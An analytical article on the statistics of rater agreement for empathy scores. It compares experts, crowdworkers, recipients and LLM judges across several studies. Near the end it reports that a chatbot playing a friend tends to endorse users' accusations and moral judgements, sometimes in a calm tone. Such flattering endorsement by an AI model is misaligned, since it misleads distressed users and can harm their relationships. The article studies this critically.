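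- MSE is the leftover variation, after allowing for how good each reply is and how lenient each rater is. Here it is 0, because Y is always exactly one point above X.

So ICC(C,1) is 3.4 / 3.4 = 1.00, and ICC(A,1) is 3.4 / (3.4 + 0.4 × 2.5) = 3.4 / 4.4 = 0.77.

An older formula, which doesn't separate leniency from other errors, gives 0.74 for these scores. Liljequist and colleagues consider it invalid when raters differ systematically. A paper that reports only that "the ICC was high" might have used any of the three formulas. Other versions measure the reliability of the average of several raters' scores, and they give higher values because averaging cancels out some of the noise.

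The small differences between 0.72, 0.73 and 0.77 don't mean much with only five replies. If the same pattern continued over thousands of replies, weighted kappa would stay at 0.73, the absolute-agreement ICC would fall from 0.77 to 0.73, and alpha would fall from 0.72 to 0.69. The consistency ICC would still be 1.00, well above all three.

### When the raters come from two cultures

Suppose X and Y come from different cultures, and researchers want to know whether people from both see empathy in the same way. The consistency ICC would show perfect agreement, even though Y's average score is one point higher. If the researchers count scores of 4 or more as "high empathy", as some medical studies do, X finds high empathy in 40% of the replies and Y in 60%.

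Reporting alpha instead doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the raters took turns being the generous one, with the same pair of scores for each reply as before:

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D | Reply E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater X | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater Y | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Alpha is still exactly 0.72, because it doesn't depend on which rater gave which score. But the two raters now differ by a point in either direction instead of consistently in one, and the consistency ICC has dropped from 1.00 to 0.70. A reader who sees only alpha can't tell a difference in leniency between two cultures from ordinary noise.

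When raters differ systematically, Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both the consistency ICC and the absolute-agreement ICC, which is much more informative than reporting only one. A consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign that some raters generally score higher than others. The gap doesn't show why, and with only one rater from each culture it can't show that culture is involved, because Y may simply be a generous person.

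Whether consistency or absolute agreement matters more depends on what the scores are for. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that consistency is enough for picking out the highest- and lowest-rated items, but a fixed cutoff or a comparison of average scores needs absolute agreement. This applies equally well to empathy. If raters X and Y rank replies the same way but always score them one point apart, a developer choosing the best of five replies could use either rater. But a researcher who had X rate German replies and Y rate Egyptian ones would find a one-point difference between the averages even if the replies were equally good.

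### Scores bunched at the top

The ICC and every chance-corrected coefficient in the table depend on how much the replies differ. Dropping the two weakest replies, A and B, from the original scores lowers weighted kappa from 0.73 to 0.31, even though raters X and Y still have the same one-point difference. Kappa falls because their disagreement is now large compared with the differences between the remaining replies.

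The extreme case is a ceiling effect, where nearly everything gets the top score. Suppose two raters score twenty replies. Each gives one reply a 4 and the rest a 5, but they choose different replies for the 4. They match on 18 replies and differ by one point on the other two. Their weighted kappa is −0.05, compared with 0.73 for X and Y, who never gave the same score.

Something close to this happened in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ES-MemEval*, a test of how well chatbots remember what a user has told them in earlier emotional-support conversations. GPT-4o rated the chatbots' conversations from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared a sample of its ratings with human ones for two versions of a chatbot:

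| | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot given the user's full history | 0.57 | 70% | 0.40 points |
| Chatbot that looked up relevant past sessions | 0.19 | 86.7% | 0.17 points |

The human ratings were heavily clustered at the maximum. By kappa, GPT-4o was much worse at rating the second chatbot than the first, but by the measures in the other two columns it was better. Chen and colleagues conclude that the low kappa is artificial and that GPT-4o's ratings captured "meaningful distinctions".

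The first half of that conclusion is fair, but the second is doubtful. In the example with twenty replies, a judge that gave every reply a 5 without reading it would match either rater 95% of the time. High exact agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell good support from bad when nearly all the scores are at the top of the scale. The low kappa is a sign that the sample contains too few weak replies to test this.

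Other fields have the same difficulty. *PIVOTSBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand relationships between people, reports a low alpha despite high overall agreement on a question where most of the answers fell into one category. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the percentage of exact matches beside kappa and alpha for this reason. James also suggests Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one category dominates. For the twenty replies, AC1 would be about 0.90. This better reflects how often the raters match, but it is no better than exact agreement at showing whether they can tell the replies apart.

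A better remedy is to collect a wider range of replies. For three of their four datasets, Kumar and colleagues drew 10 conversations from the quarter that crowdworkers had scored highest, 10 from the lowest quarter and 30 from the middle, so the experts were sure to see some replies that crowdworkers had thought poor.

### F1 scores and cutoffs

Researchers who test LLM judges often borrow a measure from machine learning called the F1 score. It treats one set of ratings as the correct answers, often the median of several experts' scores. For a yes-or-no label such as "high empathy":

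F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of replies that both the judge and the answer key label as high. FP (false positives) is the number that only the judge labels as high, and FN (false negatives) is the number that only the key does. A score of 1 means that the judge and the key label exactly the same replies as high.

To use F1 on a five-step scale, researchers can choose a cutoff and turn each score into a yes or a no. Here are the results if X's scores are the answer key and Y is the judge:

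| Score that counts as "high empathy" | F1 |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0.89 |
| 3 or more | 0.86 |
| 4 or more | 0.80 |
| 5 only | 0 |

The ratings are the same in each row. Kumar and colleagues found swings like these in real data. When they compared expert and crowd scores for whether a reply would make someone feel "accepted", F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 out of 100, depending on the cutoff.

The alternative is to calculate F1 for each step of the scale separately and average the results. This avoids the cutoff but gives no credit for near misses, so Y would score 0. It also penalises longer scales. A random guess is right about one time in three on a three-step scale but one time in seven on a seven-step scale, and careful raters have more chances to be one step off on the longer scale. In Kumar and colleagues' data, the experts' average F1 was 63.9 on EPITOME, which has three steps, and 32.0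 on Perceived Empathy, which has seven, even though their average weighted kappa was higher on Perceived Empathy.

F1 has a more basic problem for ratings of empathy because it requires a set of correct scores to compare against. Kumar and colleagues argue that reasonable experts disagree too often for their scores to count as the truth. If the raters come from two cultures, treating one group's scores as correct assumes that the other group is wrong wherever they differ.

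### What counts as "substantial" agreement?

Researchers often describe a coefficient in words. The best-known scheme, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, runs from "poor" through "fair", "moderate" and "substantial" to "almost perfect", with "substantial" covering kappas between roughly 0.6 and 0.8. For the ICC, some medical researchers use a scheme by Cicchetti, in which values of 0.75 or higher are "excellent". *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning* applies this scheme to ratings of surgical scans. Many researchers who use alpha are stricter and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

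By these standards, agreement between X and Y is "substantial" (kappa 0.73), "excellent" (absolute-agreement ICC 0.77) and good enough only for tentative conclusions (alpha 0.72), even though they never gave a reply the same score. The label can also depend on which version of a coefficient is used. In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, four reviewers scored medical guidelines. Their agreement was "substantial" when the ICC was calculated for a single reviewer's score (0.73) and "almost perfect" when it was calculated for the average of all four (0.91).

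The thresholds for acceptable agreement are conventions and aren't based on how much error a study of empathy can tolerate. A coefficient of 0.6 might be fine for showing that one chatbot is much more empathic than another across a thousand conversations, but the same coefficient would be worrying if a single rating decided whether someone in distress got a call back.

Kumar and colleagues refer to the "inherent arbitrariness" of the labels and instead use the experts' agreement with each other as a benchmark. For each question, they compare it with an LLM's agreement with the experts. This allows for questions that are hard for everybody, but it also makes the benchmark easy to meet when a question is vague, so an LLM can match the experts on a question that nobody can answer reliably. The comparison therefore needs to include the experts' own coefficient, with a confidence interval because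 a coefficient from a small sample could easily have been quite different.

### Agreement after discussion

All these calculations assume that the raters worked independently. Suppose X and Y meet to compare notes, and Y, who is junior, agrees to lower every score by a point. Every coefficient in the first table then rises to 1.00, but only because Y deferred to X. A different pair of raters might have settled on Y's original scores instead.

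Discussion between raters is useful before or after they score the replies used to calculate agreement. In communication research, raters usually train together until they reach a minimum level of agreement. If they then score new replies separately, the coefficient for those replies is a fair measure of how consistent trained raters are in applying the scheme. Kumar and colleagues gave their three experts only a brief overview and had them score everything independently, and therefore regard the resulting agreement as a lower bound on what training could achieve. The experts discussed some conversations after scoring them, but only to understand why their scores differed. Researchers who want a single agreed score for each reply can calculate the coefficient from the original scores and then let the raters settle their differences.

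When raters come from different cultures, even training before the scoring can hide some of the cultural difference that the researchers set out to measure. People where Y grew up might give a warm offer of practical help a 5. If Y learns during training that it deserves a 3, the raters will agree more closely on the new replies, but their scores will reflect less of the difference between their cultures.

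## How far do raters agree in practice?

Experts agree moderately well with each other about how empathic a reply is, but much less with lay readers. In both cases, agreement varies widely from question to question. The most detailed evidence comes from a February 2026 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Kumar and colleagues, which compared three experts, a large group of crowdworkers and three LLMs on the same 200 conversations.

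Kumar and colleagues tested four instruments (EmpatheticDialogues, EPITOME, Perceived Empathy and Lend an Ear), each on its own set of 50 conversations. All the conversations were in English and between strangers. The instruments contain 21 questions in total, so each expert gave 1,050 scores. For three of the sets, the researchers used crowd scores that the datasets' creators had published. For Lend an Ear, they recruited 150 crowdworkers themselves.

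### Where experts agree

The median weighted kappa between experts was 0.58. Krippendorff's alpha for all three experts ranged from 0.29 to 0.78, depending on the question, with a median of 0.55. Kumar and colleagues note that trained raters have reached an alpha of 0.73 with another scheme for scoring comforting messages, so more training might have raised these figures.

The three experts all co-wrote the paper. Two are senior communication professors, and the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them. They may agree partly because people in the same field learn the same idea of a good reply. Three nurses or three priests might agree with one another just as closely but give different scores.

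This table gives the weighted kappas for ten of the 21 questions. The first column of figures shows the median kappa for the three pairs of experts. The other two show how well the LLM (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and the crowdworkers each agreed with the experts' median score.

| Question | Experts with each other | LLM with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical support (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
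| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging the person to say more (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Unsolicited advice (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Would feel understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Empathy, as a single score (EmpatheticDialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
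| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

With only 50 conversations per question, a kappa of 0.58 has a margin of error of about ±0.2. The order of neighbouring rows could therefore easily be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for chance to explain.

Experts agreed most about acts that are easy to see in the text, such as explorations, where raters can look for questions, and practical support, where they can look for suggestions. They agreed much less on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings. Kumar and colleagues think this is because a transcript doesn't show what the supporter intended or how the other person felt, so raters have to guess.

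That explanation doesn't fit every question. The experts' kappa was 0.60 for whether a reply would make a stranger feel understood, which nobody can observe, but 0.43 for paraphrasing, which is visible in the text. This may be because the Perceived Empathy questions overlap heavily. If the experts answered most of them from one overall impression, they only needed to agree on which replies were good, even if they disagreed about why.

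The median also doesn't show which experts disagreed. On interpretations, two experts agreed well (0.62), while the third agreed poorly with both (0.26 and 0.29). Validating emotions has a similar pattern, with kappas of 0.58, 0.39 and 0.25. One expert seems to have had a different idea of what counts as communicating understanding, since a question that was simply too vague should have produced low agreement in all three pairs. Clearer instructions might fix that, but they would rule out one expert's reading.

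### Crowdworkers

Crowdworkers' scores were much further from the experts'. Kumar and colleagues give the median kappa as 0.33 in the results section of their preprint and 0.20 in the discussion. The 21 values in their table have a median of 0.33, so 0.20 is probably a mistake.

On average, crowdworkers also gave higher scores than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In the EPITOME set, crowdworkers found a strong interpretation in 50% of conversations and experts in 20%. Kumar and colleagues call this "empathy inflation" and suggest that lay readers give people credit for meaning well. That may be right, but three of the 21 questions are about faults, such as dismissing someone's emotions. If a crowdworker scores those higher too, the cause is a general habit of giving higher numbers (a response style) rather than generosity.

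Differences in leniency between raters also lower weighted kappa, so it would have helped to report a consistency ICC, which they don't affect. If that ICC were much higher than 0.33, crowdworkers would be suitable for ranking replies, though not for judging them against a fixed standard.

Leniency doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because some crowdworkers and experts saw different kinds of behaviour in the same reply. In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody has. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions, a third thought it encouraged them to say more, and a fourth thought it showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations where the experts scored the reply as dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation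 or understanding, while no two experts ever disagreed in this way.

Careless work or a lack of training doesn't seem to fully explain the low agreement. The EPITOME crowdworkers had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice scores, yet their kappa with the experts on explorations was only 0.51. Averaging several people's scores didn't remove the disagreement either. The Lend an Ear conversations had a median of three crowdworkers each, and the kappas for that instrument ranged from 0.12 to 0.43.

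Kumar and colleagues conclude that the crowd falls short of experts, which is right for most of the questions but isn't true of lay readers and empathy in general. On emotional reactions in EPITOME, crowdworkers agreed with the experts' median score (0.70) better than the experts agreed with each other (0.53). They also did slightly better than the experts on three other questions, which covered interpretations, relevance and fluency. Differing from the experts doesn't prove that the crowd was wrong, since crowdworkers' scores were closer than the experts' to those given by the people who had received the replies.

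### Is the LLM as good as an expert?

Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026) reports the study's main result, that LLMs judge empathy in text almost as well as experts and much better than other people. Gemini's median kappa with the experts was 0.60, compared with 0.58 among the experts. Gemini's kappa exceeded 0.58 on 15 of the 21 questions.

These two numbers aren't quite comparable. Kumar and colleagues compared each expert with one other expert, but they compared Gemini with the median of all three. A median cancels out some of each expert's quirks, which makes it easier to agree with. Suppose a fourth expert joined the panel and agreed with each of the others at ρ = 0.58. If the raters' errors are independent and nobody is more lenient than anybody else, the fourth expert's weighted kappa with the average of the other three would be:

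κ = 2ρ / (1 + ρ + (1 − ρ)/3) = 1.16 / 1.72 = 0.67

The numerator is twice the variation that the new expert shares with the panel. The denominator is the new expert's total variation, set at 1, plus the variation in the panel's average, where averaging has removed two-thirds of the noise. Using the panel's median instead of its average would lower the answer slightly, perhaps to 0.65. Gemini's 0.60 is therefore close to expert level but probably a little below it.

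The supplementary material supports this with a second set of kappas between LLMs and experts, broken down by model. For prompts that included a few scored examples, the median kappa across the 21 questions is 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.40 for GPT-4o. Gemini exceeds 0.58 on only five questions. Kumar and colleagues may have compared each model with one expert at a time here, which would explain much of the drop. If so, 0.53 is the fairer number to compare with the experts' 0.58, and GPT-4o was clearly worse than an expert.

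The LLMs also received more guidance than the experts, who had only a brief overview of each instrument. The LLMs' prompt began with a long guide to good support, which the researchers had written from their own reading of the literature. The guide included instructions to validate feelings before offering solutions and to ask permission before giving advice. The prompt then gave three examples with the experts' scores. An LLM that agrees with the experts after this preparation can apply their standard to new conversations, which is useful, but the agreement doesn't show that it would arrive at that standard unaided or that the standard suits everyone whose messages it scores.

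The three LLMs' agreement with each other is also weak evidence that their ratings are right. Their median alpha was 0.60, slightly higher than the experts' 0.55. But they were all given the same guide and examples, and models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

The models' agreement with the experts was far below average on whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions. Gemini's kappa with the experts was 0.17, and no model in the supplementary material scored above 0.14, while the experts' kappa with one another was 0.49. A company that wants an LLM to catch harmful replies probably cares more about this question than any other in the study. Dismissive replies may have been rare in the sample, which would lower every kappa, but the experts scored the same sample.

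Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight in *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is." The data mostly support him. Across the 21 questions, the kappas between experts correlated at 0.67 with those between the LLM and the experts, so the LLM tended to agree more with experts on questions where the experts agreed more with each other. The question about dismissing emotions was an exception, because experts agreed reasonably well on it but the LLM did poorly.

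### Higher figures in health research

Some studies of medical and mental-health conversations report much higher agreement. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior eye doctor, a junior eye doctor and an LLM scored AI answers to patients' questions in a sample of 640 items. For empathy, the two doctors gave the same score 82.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. The LLM agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.79 for the senior doctor and 0.74 for the junior one.

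The senior doctor gave lower empathy scores than both the junior doctor and the LLM. The LLM may have agreed with each doctor more than they agreed with each other because its strictness lay between theirs, which would produce this result even without any special insight. Kumar and colleagues found that LLM scores typically fell between those of experts and the crowd, which would have the same effect.

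The doctors seem to have given most answers one of two scores. Their exact match of 82.2% and kappa of 0.65 imply that they would have matched about 49% of the time by chance, which is very high for a scale with several steps in regular use. Their weighted kappa (0.649) was also almost identical to their ordinary kappa (0.650), although giving partial credit for near misses usually makes a difference. It is easier to agree on whether an answer is kind or merely adequate than to agree on where it belongs on a seven-step scale.

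*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* used an LLM to score components of empathy in therapy sessions. Three people rated 50 utterances for each component to check the LLM's scoring. The study's ICCs were 0.749 for interpretation, 0.732 for exploration, 0.658 for reflection and 0.601 for emotional reactions.

Interpretation had the highest agreement in the therapy study, but almost the lowest agreement between experts in Kumar and colleagues' data. The therapy study is some evidence that interpretation isn't always difficult to rate. It doesn't show that interpretation is easy to rate, because with 50 utterances the difference between 0.749 and 0.601 could easily be chance. A rater may find it easier to judge a single utterance from a trained therapist, who reflects feelings back in a recognisable way, than a stranger's reply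 on Reddit.

Agreement among raters also tends to be higher when they prepare together. In *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression*, two experts agreed on a definition for each step of the scale before scoring. A third expert who hadn't taken part in that discussion might well have scored the answers differently.

A high agreement figure can be hard to interpret. *NeuroCon-AutismNet* describes a system that talks to parents in English, Spanish and Hindi as part of screening children for autism. Fifty clinicians, researchers and speech therapists scored its replies for empathy and clarity from 1 to 5, and the reported Cohen's kappa is 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and the researchers do not explain how they calculated it for fifty. They also describe 0.82 as a score for clarity, so it may not cover empathy.

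If the kappa of 0.82 covers empathy, it is surprisingly high. The raters gave 90% of the samples a 4 or 5 for empathy. Two raters who each gave a 4 or 5 to a random 90% of samples would agree 82% of the time on whether a sample scored at least 4 (0.9² + 0.1²). To reach a kappa of 0.82 on that judgement, they would have to agree about 97% of the time. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote, and a kappa calculated after that step would be too high.

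A further reason for high figures is that some researchers report the reliability of an average instead of a single person's score. If r is the ICC for one rater, the ICC for the average of k raters is:

ICC for the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Averaging scores across raters can make them much more reliable. Rennie, Burke and Toukmanian, in *Counsellor Communication Style as a Determinant of Rater-Perceived Empathy*, had four trained raters score recordings of counsellors. The ICC averaged 0.32 for pairs of raters, which most researchers would consider poor, but was 0.65 for all four together. This matches the Spearman-Brown formula, 4 × 0.32 / (1 + 3 × 0.32) = 0.65. By the same formula, an ICC of 0.86 for the average of three raters corresponds to only 0.67 for one. The higher figure is the right one if researchers use the average in their analysis, but it is misleading if readers take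 it to mean that any one of the raters would be enough.

### Agreement about what?

Rennie and colleagues mainly wanted to test Chinsky and Rappaport's 1970 objection to the whole method of rating empathy, rather than to study reliability.

The objection concerned Charles Truax's scale for what he called accurate empathy. He defined this as both sensitivity to the client's current feelings and the ability to express that understanding in language that suits the client. A rater therefore needs to hear the client. A therapist who says "You sound furious with him" is showing accurate empathy if the client is furious, but not if the client is frightened.

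In a 1966 study, Truax gave four raters recordings of therapy sessions both with and without the client's speech. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.68, about as high as the scale's reliability allowed, so the raters gave much the same scores whether or not they could hear the client. Chinsky and Rappaport concluded that the raters were responding to something else, such as the therapist's way of speaking. High agreement would then show only that the raters all liked the same manner. Truax (1972) replied in *The meaning and reliability of accurate empathy ratings*.

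His original study had weaknesses that could have produced the result by accident. All the recordings came from five therapists, so raters could have learned to recognise the voices and decided early on who was good. Rennie and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 64 student counsellors. Each had a seven-minute interview with one of nine volunteers, who talked about a difficulty with someone important to them. The four raters scored the full recordings and had to return those scores before they received the versions without the client.

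As a further precaution, both versions came from the same part of the interview for half the counsellors and from different parts for the other half. A rater who remembered an earlier score for a particular exchange could be influenced by it only in the first group. The correlations were 0.61 for the same part and 0.51 for different parts.

Noise in the ratings limits how high the correlation of 0.61 could have been. The four raters' average scores had a reliability of 0.65 with the client's half of the conversation and 0.69 without it. Even if the client's words made no difference, the expected correlation would be about √(0.65 × 0.69) = 0.67. Dividing 0.61 by 0.67 gives 0.91, so removing the client's words changed the underlying ranking of the counsellors very little. The same calculation for different parts of the interview gives 0.76. These figures are probably overestimates, because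 the same four people scored both versions and any fondness for a particular voice would affect both scores.

Counsellors' open invitations to talk correlated with empathy scores at 0.39 when raters could hear the client and 0.38 when they could not. The correlation for a warm, energetic tone of voice was also almost the same in both versions (0.32 and 0.34). Rennie and colleagues conclude that raters attend mainly to the counsellor's style and less to whether the response fits what the client has just said.

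There are other ways to read this. Counsellors often repeat what a client has said, so a rater who hears only the counsellor can reconstruct much of the client's side. Counsellors who ask open questions may also understand their clients best, in which case style would be a reasonable guide to accuracy. But a rater who relies on style will be wrong when style and accuracy don't match, such as when a counsellor with a lovely manner has misunderstood the problem.

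The objection applies to newer instruments too. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the experts agreed most about questions and advice, which a rater could largely score without reading the distressed person's message. They agreed less about paraphrasing, interpretations and dismissing emotions, which depend more on understanding that person because the rater has to compare the reply with the message. Researchers could easily repeat Truax's test with text by hiding the original message from some raters, or from an LLM judge, and checking how much the scores change.

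In the counselling study, two of the raters came from a community organisation in Guelph, Ontario, and two were graduate students at York University in Toronto. The Guelph pair gave an average score of 1.67 and the York pair 2.35. This difference was far larger than any effect of whether raters could hear the client. It may be entirely because the two groups had learned to rate empathy with different versions of the scale.

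### Agreement about emotions and their strength

Distress scores raise a different problem, because a rater has to decide whether an emotion is present before deciding how strong it is. Raters can disagree on either decision, and Öhman and colleagues separate the two kinds of disagreement.

The first text was Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Three research assistants read the whole book, then went through it in 1,677 short pieces, choosing up to three of eight emotions for each. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness, which is too low for the labels to be usable by the usual standards.

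Part of the problem was that one assistant chose an emotion for only 184 pieces, while the other two did so for 1,593 and 1,369. Because the assistants could also select "no emotion", a blank field didn't mean that a reader had found none. If researchers treat blanks as answers, missing labels look like disagreement. Öhman and colleagues therefore also calculated agreement for just the 184 pieces that assistant had labelled.

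Literary fiction is an extreme case, since Hemingway leaves most of the emotion unstated. For disagreement about strength, Öhman and colleagues turned to the English part of BRIGHTER, where between 5 and 30 people rated each of 5,655 short texts from 0 to 3 for each emotion. Suppose six people rate the sadness in two posts:

| | Scores | Disagreement over presence | Disagreement over strength |
|---|---|---|---|
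| Post A | 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Post B | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0.6 |

For both posts, half the raters scored two points higher than the other half, so a coefficient based on squared differences would count the same amount of disagreement in each. But the raters of post A disagree about whether the writer is sad at all, while the raters of post B all see the sadness.

To measure disagreement over presence, Öhman and colleagues use binary entropy:

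H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of raters who gave a score above 0. H is 0 when all raters agree on whether the emotion is present, and 1 when they split evenly. To measure disagreement over strength, Öhman and colleagues average the difference in scores across every pair of raters who saw the emotion, provided at least three did. In post B, nine of the 15 pairs differ by two points and the other six don't differ, so the average is 18 / 15 = 1.2. Dividing by 2, the largest possible difference between scores from 1 to 3, gives 0.6.

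A low figure for disagreement over strength is only limited evidence that raters agree, because the method makes agreement fairly likely. It excludes anyone who missed the emotion and gives the rest only three scores to choose from. Disagreement over presence is also measured on a different scale, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If one rater in ten misses an emotion, the disagreement over presence is 0.47. If all ten see it and one scores it a single step higher than the rest, the disagreement over strength is only 0.10.

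A distress scale that starts at 1, such as CultureCare's, covers only passages already marked as distressed. An agreement coefficient for such a scale would leave out every passage where one reader saw distress and another saw none. Readers are likely to split this way over a restrained message from someone in serious trouble, and their disagreement would not affect the agreement figure.

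## Whose ratings should count: the person in distress, lay readers or experts?

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot, "My sister left me out of her birthday dinner. She's always wanted to humiliate me." The chatbot answers, "That must have hurt so much. She did this on purpose, and you deserve better." The woman feels understood and would give the reply the highest score. A stranger thinks the reply is kind. A counsellor notices that it treats the woman's guess about her sister's motives as a fact.

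The person in distress, lay readers and experts can all be right, because they are judging different things. The choice of raters therefore partly determines what the empathy score means.

### What each rater can know

Ratings from the person in distress should count most if the aim is to measure perceived empathy, because everyone else has to guess how the reply felt. *In praise of empathic AI* prioritizes the recipient's perspective for this reason. It leaves open whether an LLM can ever be empathic and focuses on how recipients perceive its replies, because people could benefit if more of them felt heard and cared for.

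Recipients also differ in what they experience as empathy. *Proxy patients' perceptions of genetic counselor empathy responses* describes four styles that earlier research found among therapy clients. In the cognitive style, clients feel that the therapist understands them accurately, and in the affective style, that the therapist takes part in their feelings. In the sharing style, the therapist discloses personal experiences or opinions, and in the nurturant style, the therapist is supportive and attentive. A client who values sharing might welcome a reply that begins "My sister did the same to me", which would count as a fault in Lend an Ear. An outside rater doesn't know which style the client values.

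But people may score a reply generously out of politeness, and they often have no other reply to compare it with. A reply can also make someone feel understood without helping them. The woman may feel better tonight but be less willing to ring her sister tomorrow.

Most users aren't specialists, so a lay reader's reaction is a reasonable guess at a typical user's. Researchers can also ask twenty lay readers about the same reply, but each reply has only one recipient. However, a lay reader isn't upset, hasn't been waiting for an answer and has no stake in the events described.

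The argument for using expert ratings is that some replies feel good but do harm. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* (2026), the psychologist Desmond Ong warns that validating language "in the wrong context, could actually be very harmful", for example when someone is considering suicide. A person in that state may be especially unlikely to object to a reply that agrees with them. Experts can at least recognise when a reply does this, though they can't prove from their training alone that it does harm in a particular case.

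### Why recipients' scores look more like the crowd's

The Perceived Empathy dataset includes scores on six of the nine items from the people who had shared their troubles, so Kumar and colleagues could compare these recipients with outside raters. The median weighted kappa with the recipients was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that this may be an artefact. Recipients may not want to mark down a stranger who tried to help, and crowdworkers may feel the same. If both groups inflate their scores, the scores will be close even if the groups disagree about which replies are better.

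Weighted kappa makes this explanation plausible because it penalises differences in leniency. Here is an invented and exaggerated example with six replies, scored from 1 to 7:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Kappa with recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | |
| Crowd | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 0.33 |
| Experts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.11 |

The kappas in this example match the medians in the real data. The experts separate the better replies from the worse ones exactly as the recipients do, while the crowd gets two of the six wrong. The experts' kappa is lower only because they score everything four points lower. Measured by correlation with the recipients' scores, the experts would come out ahead, at 1.00 to the crowd's 0.33. Kumar and colleagues don't report these correlations, so we can't tell from their kappas which group better understood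 what recipients liked.

Another possible explanation is that the experts scored how well each reply followed principles of good support, whether or not the discloser noticed. That would be reasonable for a question about unsolicited advice, but these six items ask how the reply would make the discloser feel, and the discloser had already answered. If the experts were scoring the quality of the support, their scores are not evidence of how understood the disclosers felt.

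Both kappas are also low. Even the crowd's 0.33 is well below the experts' agreement with one another, so neither group is a good substitute for asking the recipient.

### What lay readers miss

*What Users Cannot See* tests the claim that experts notice things that other people don't. The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times: once without a role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges scored the replies for nine behaviours. The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding which scores tend to rise and fall together, and it produced three groups:

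- **Soothe:** validating feelings, calming the person down and affirming their worth.
- **Reframe:** offering another interpretation, explaining why a reaction is normal and gently questioning the person's moral judgement.
- **Endorse:** agreeing with the person's explanation of events, agreeing with their judgement of other people and intensifying the emotion.

Endorse was almost unrelated to Soothe (a correlation of 0.04) and to Reframe (−0.10), so a reply can be very comforting whether or not it takes the person's side. The chatbot's reply to the woman soothes and endorses, while a reply such as "That must have hurt. Could there be another reason she didn't ask you?" soothes and reframes.

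Giving GPT-5.6 the role of a friend or therapist made it more soothing than giving it no role, by 0.35 standard deviations for the friend and 0.48 for the therapist. But the friend role increased Endorse by 0.21 and reduced Reframe by 0.08, while the therapist role reduced Endorse by 0.10 and increased Reframe by 0.22. As a friend, the model endorsed mostly by agreeing with people's explanations and moral judgements. It wasn't reliably more likely to heighten their emotions than it was as a therapist, so it could confirm an accusation in a calm tone.

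Two annotators from a university's counselling programme then scored 60 of the replies without knowing the roles. The researchers included many replies with high Endorse scores because endorsement was otherwise fairly uncommon. They also recruited 94 adults in the United States as lay readers. Each read one post and its three replies, scored the same nine behaviours and rated how helpful each reply was. About three lay readers scored each reply.

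| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| LLM judges with the experts' average (kappa) | 0.67–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Lay average with the experts' average (kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| One lay reader with another (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Behaviours both experts saw that a lay majority also saw | 86% | 67% | 60% |
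| Behaviours neither expert saw that a lay majority didn't see either | 59% | 80% | 86% |

For Endorse, lay majorities found 18 (60%) of the 30 instances that both experts had marked. These should have been the clearest cases, because instances that only one expert saw didn't count. Lay readers made the opposite mistake with Soothe, seeing comfort in 41% of the cases where neither expert did.

Endorsement was hard for the experts too. Their kappa of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so their true agreement could be barely better than chance. The lay detection rate is also uncertain (42% to 75%) and isn't clearly lower than the 67% for Reframe.

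The lay average matched the experts' average on Endorse about as well as the experts matched each other (0.41 and 0.40). Averaging favors the lay readers in this comparison, but the match still suggests that part of their problem is noise. A larger panel would reduce that noise but wouldn't help with endorsements that nearly everybody overlooks.

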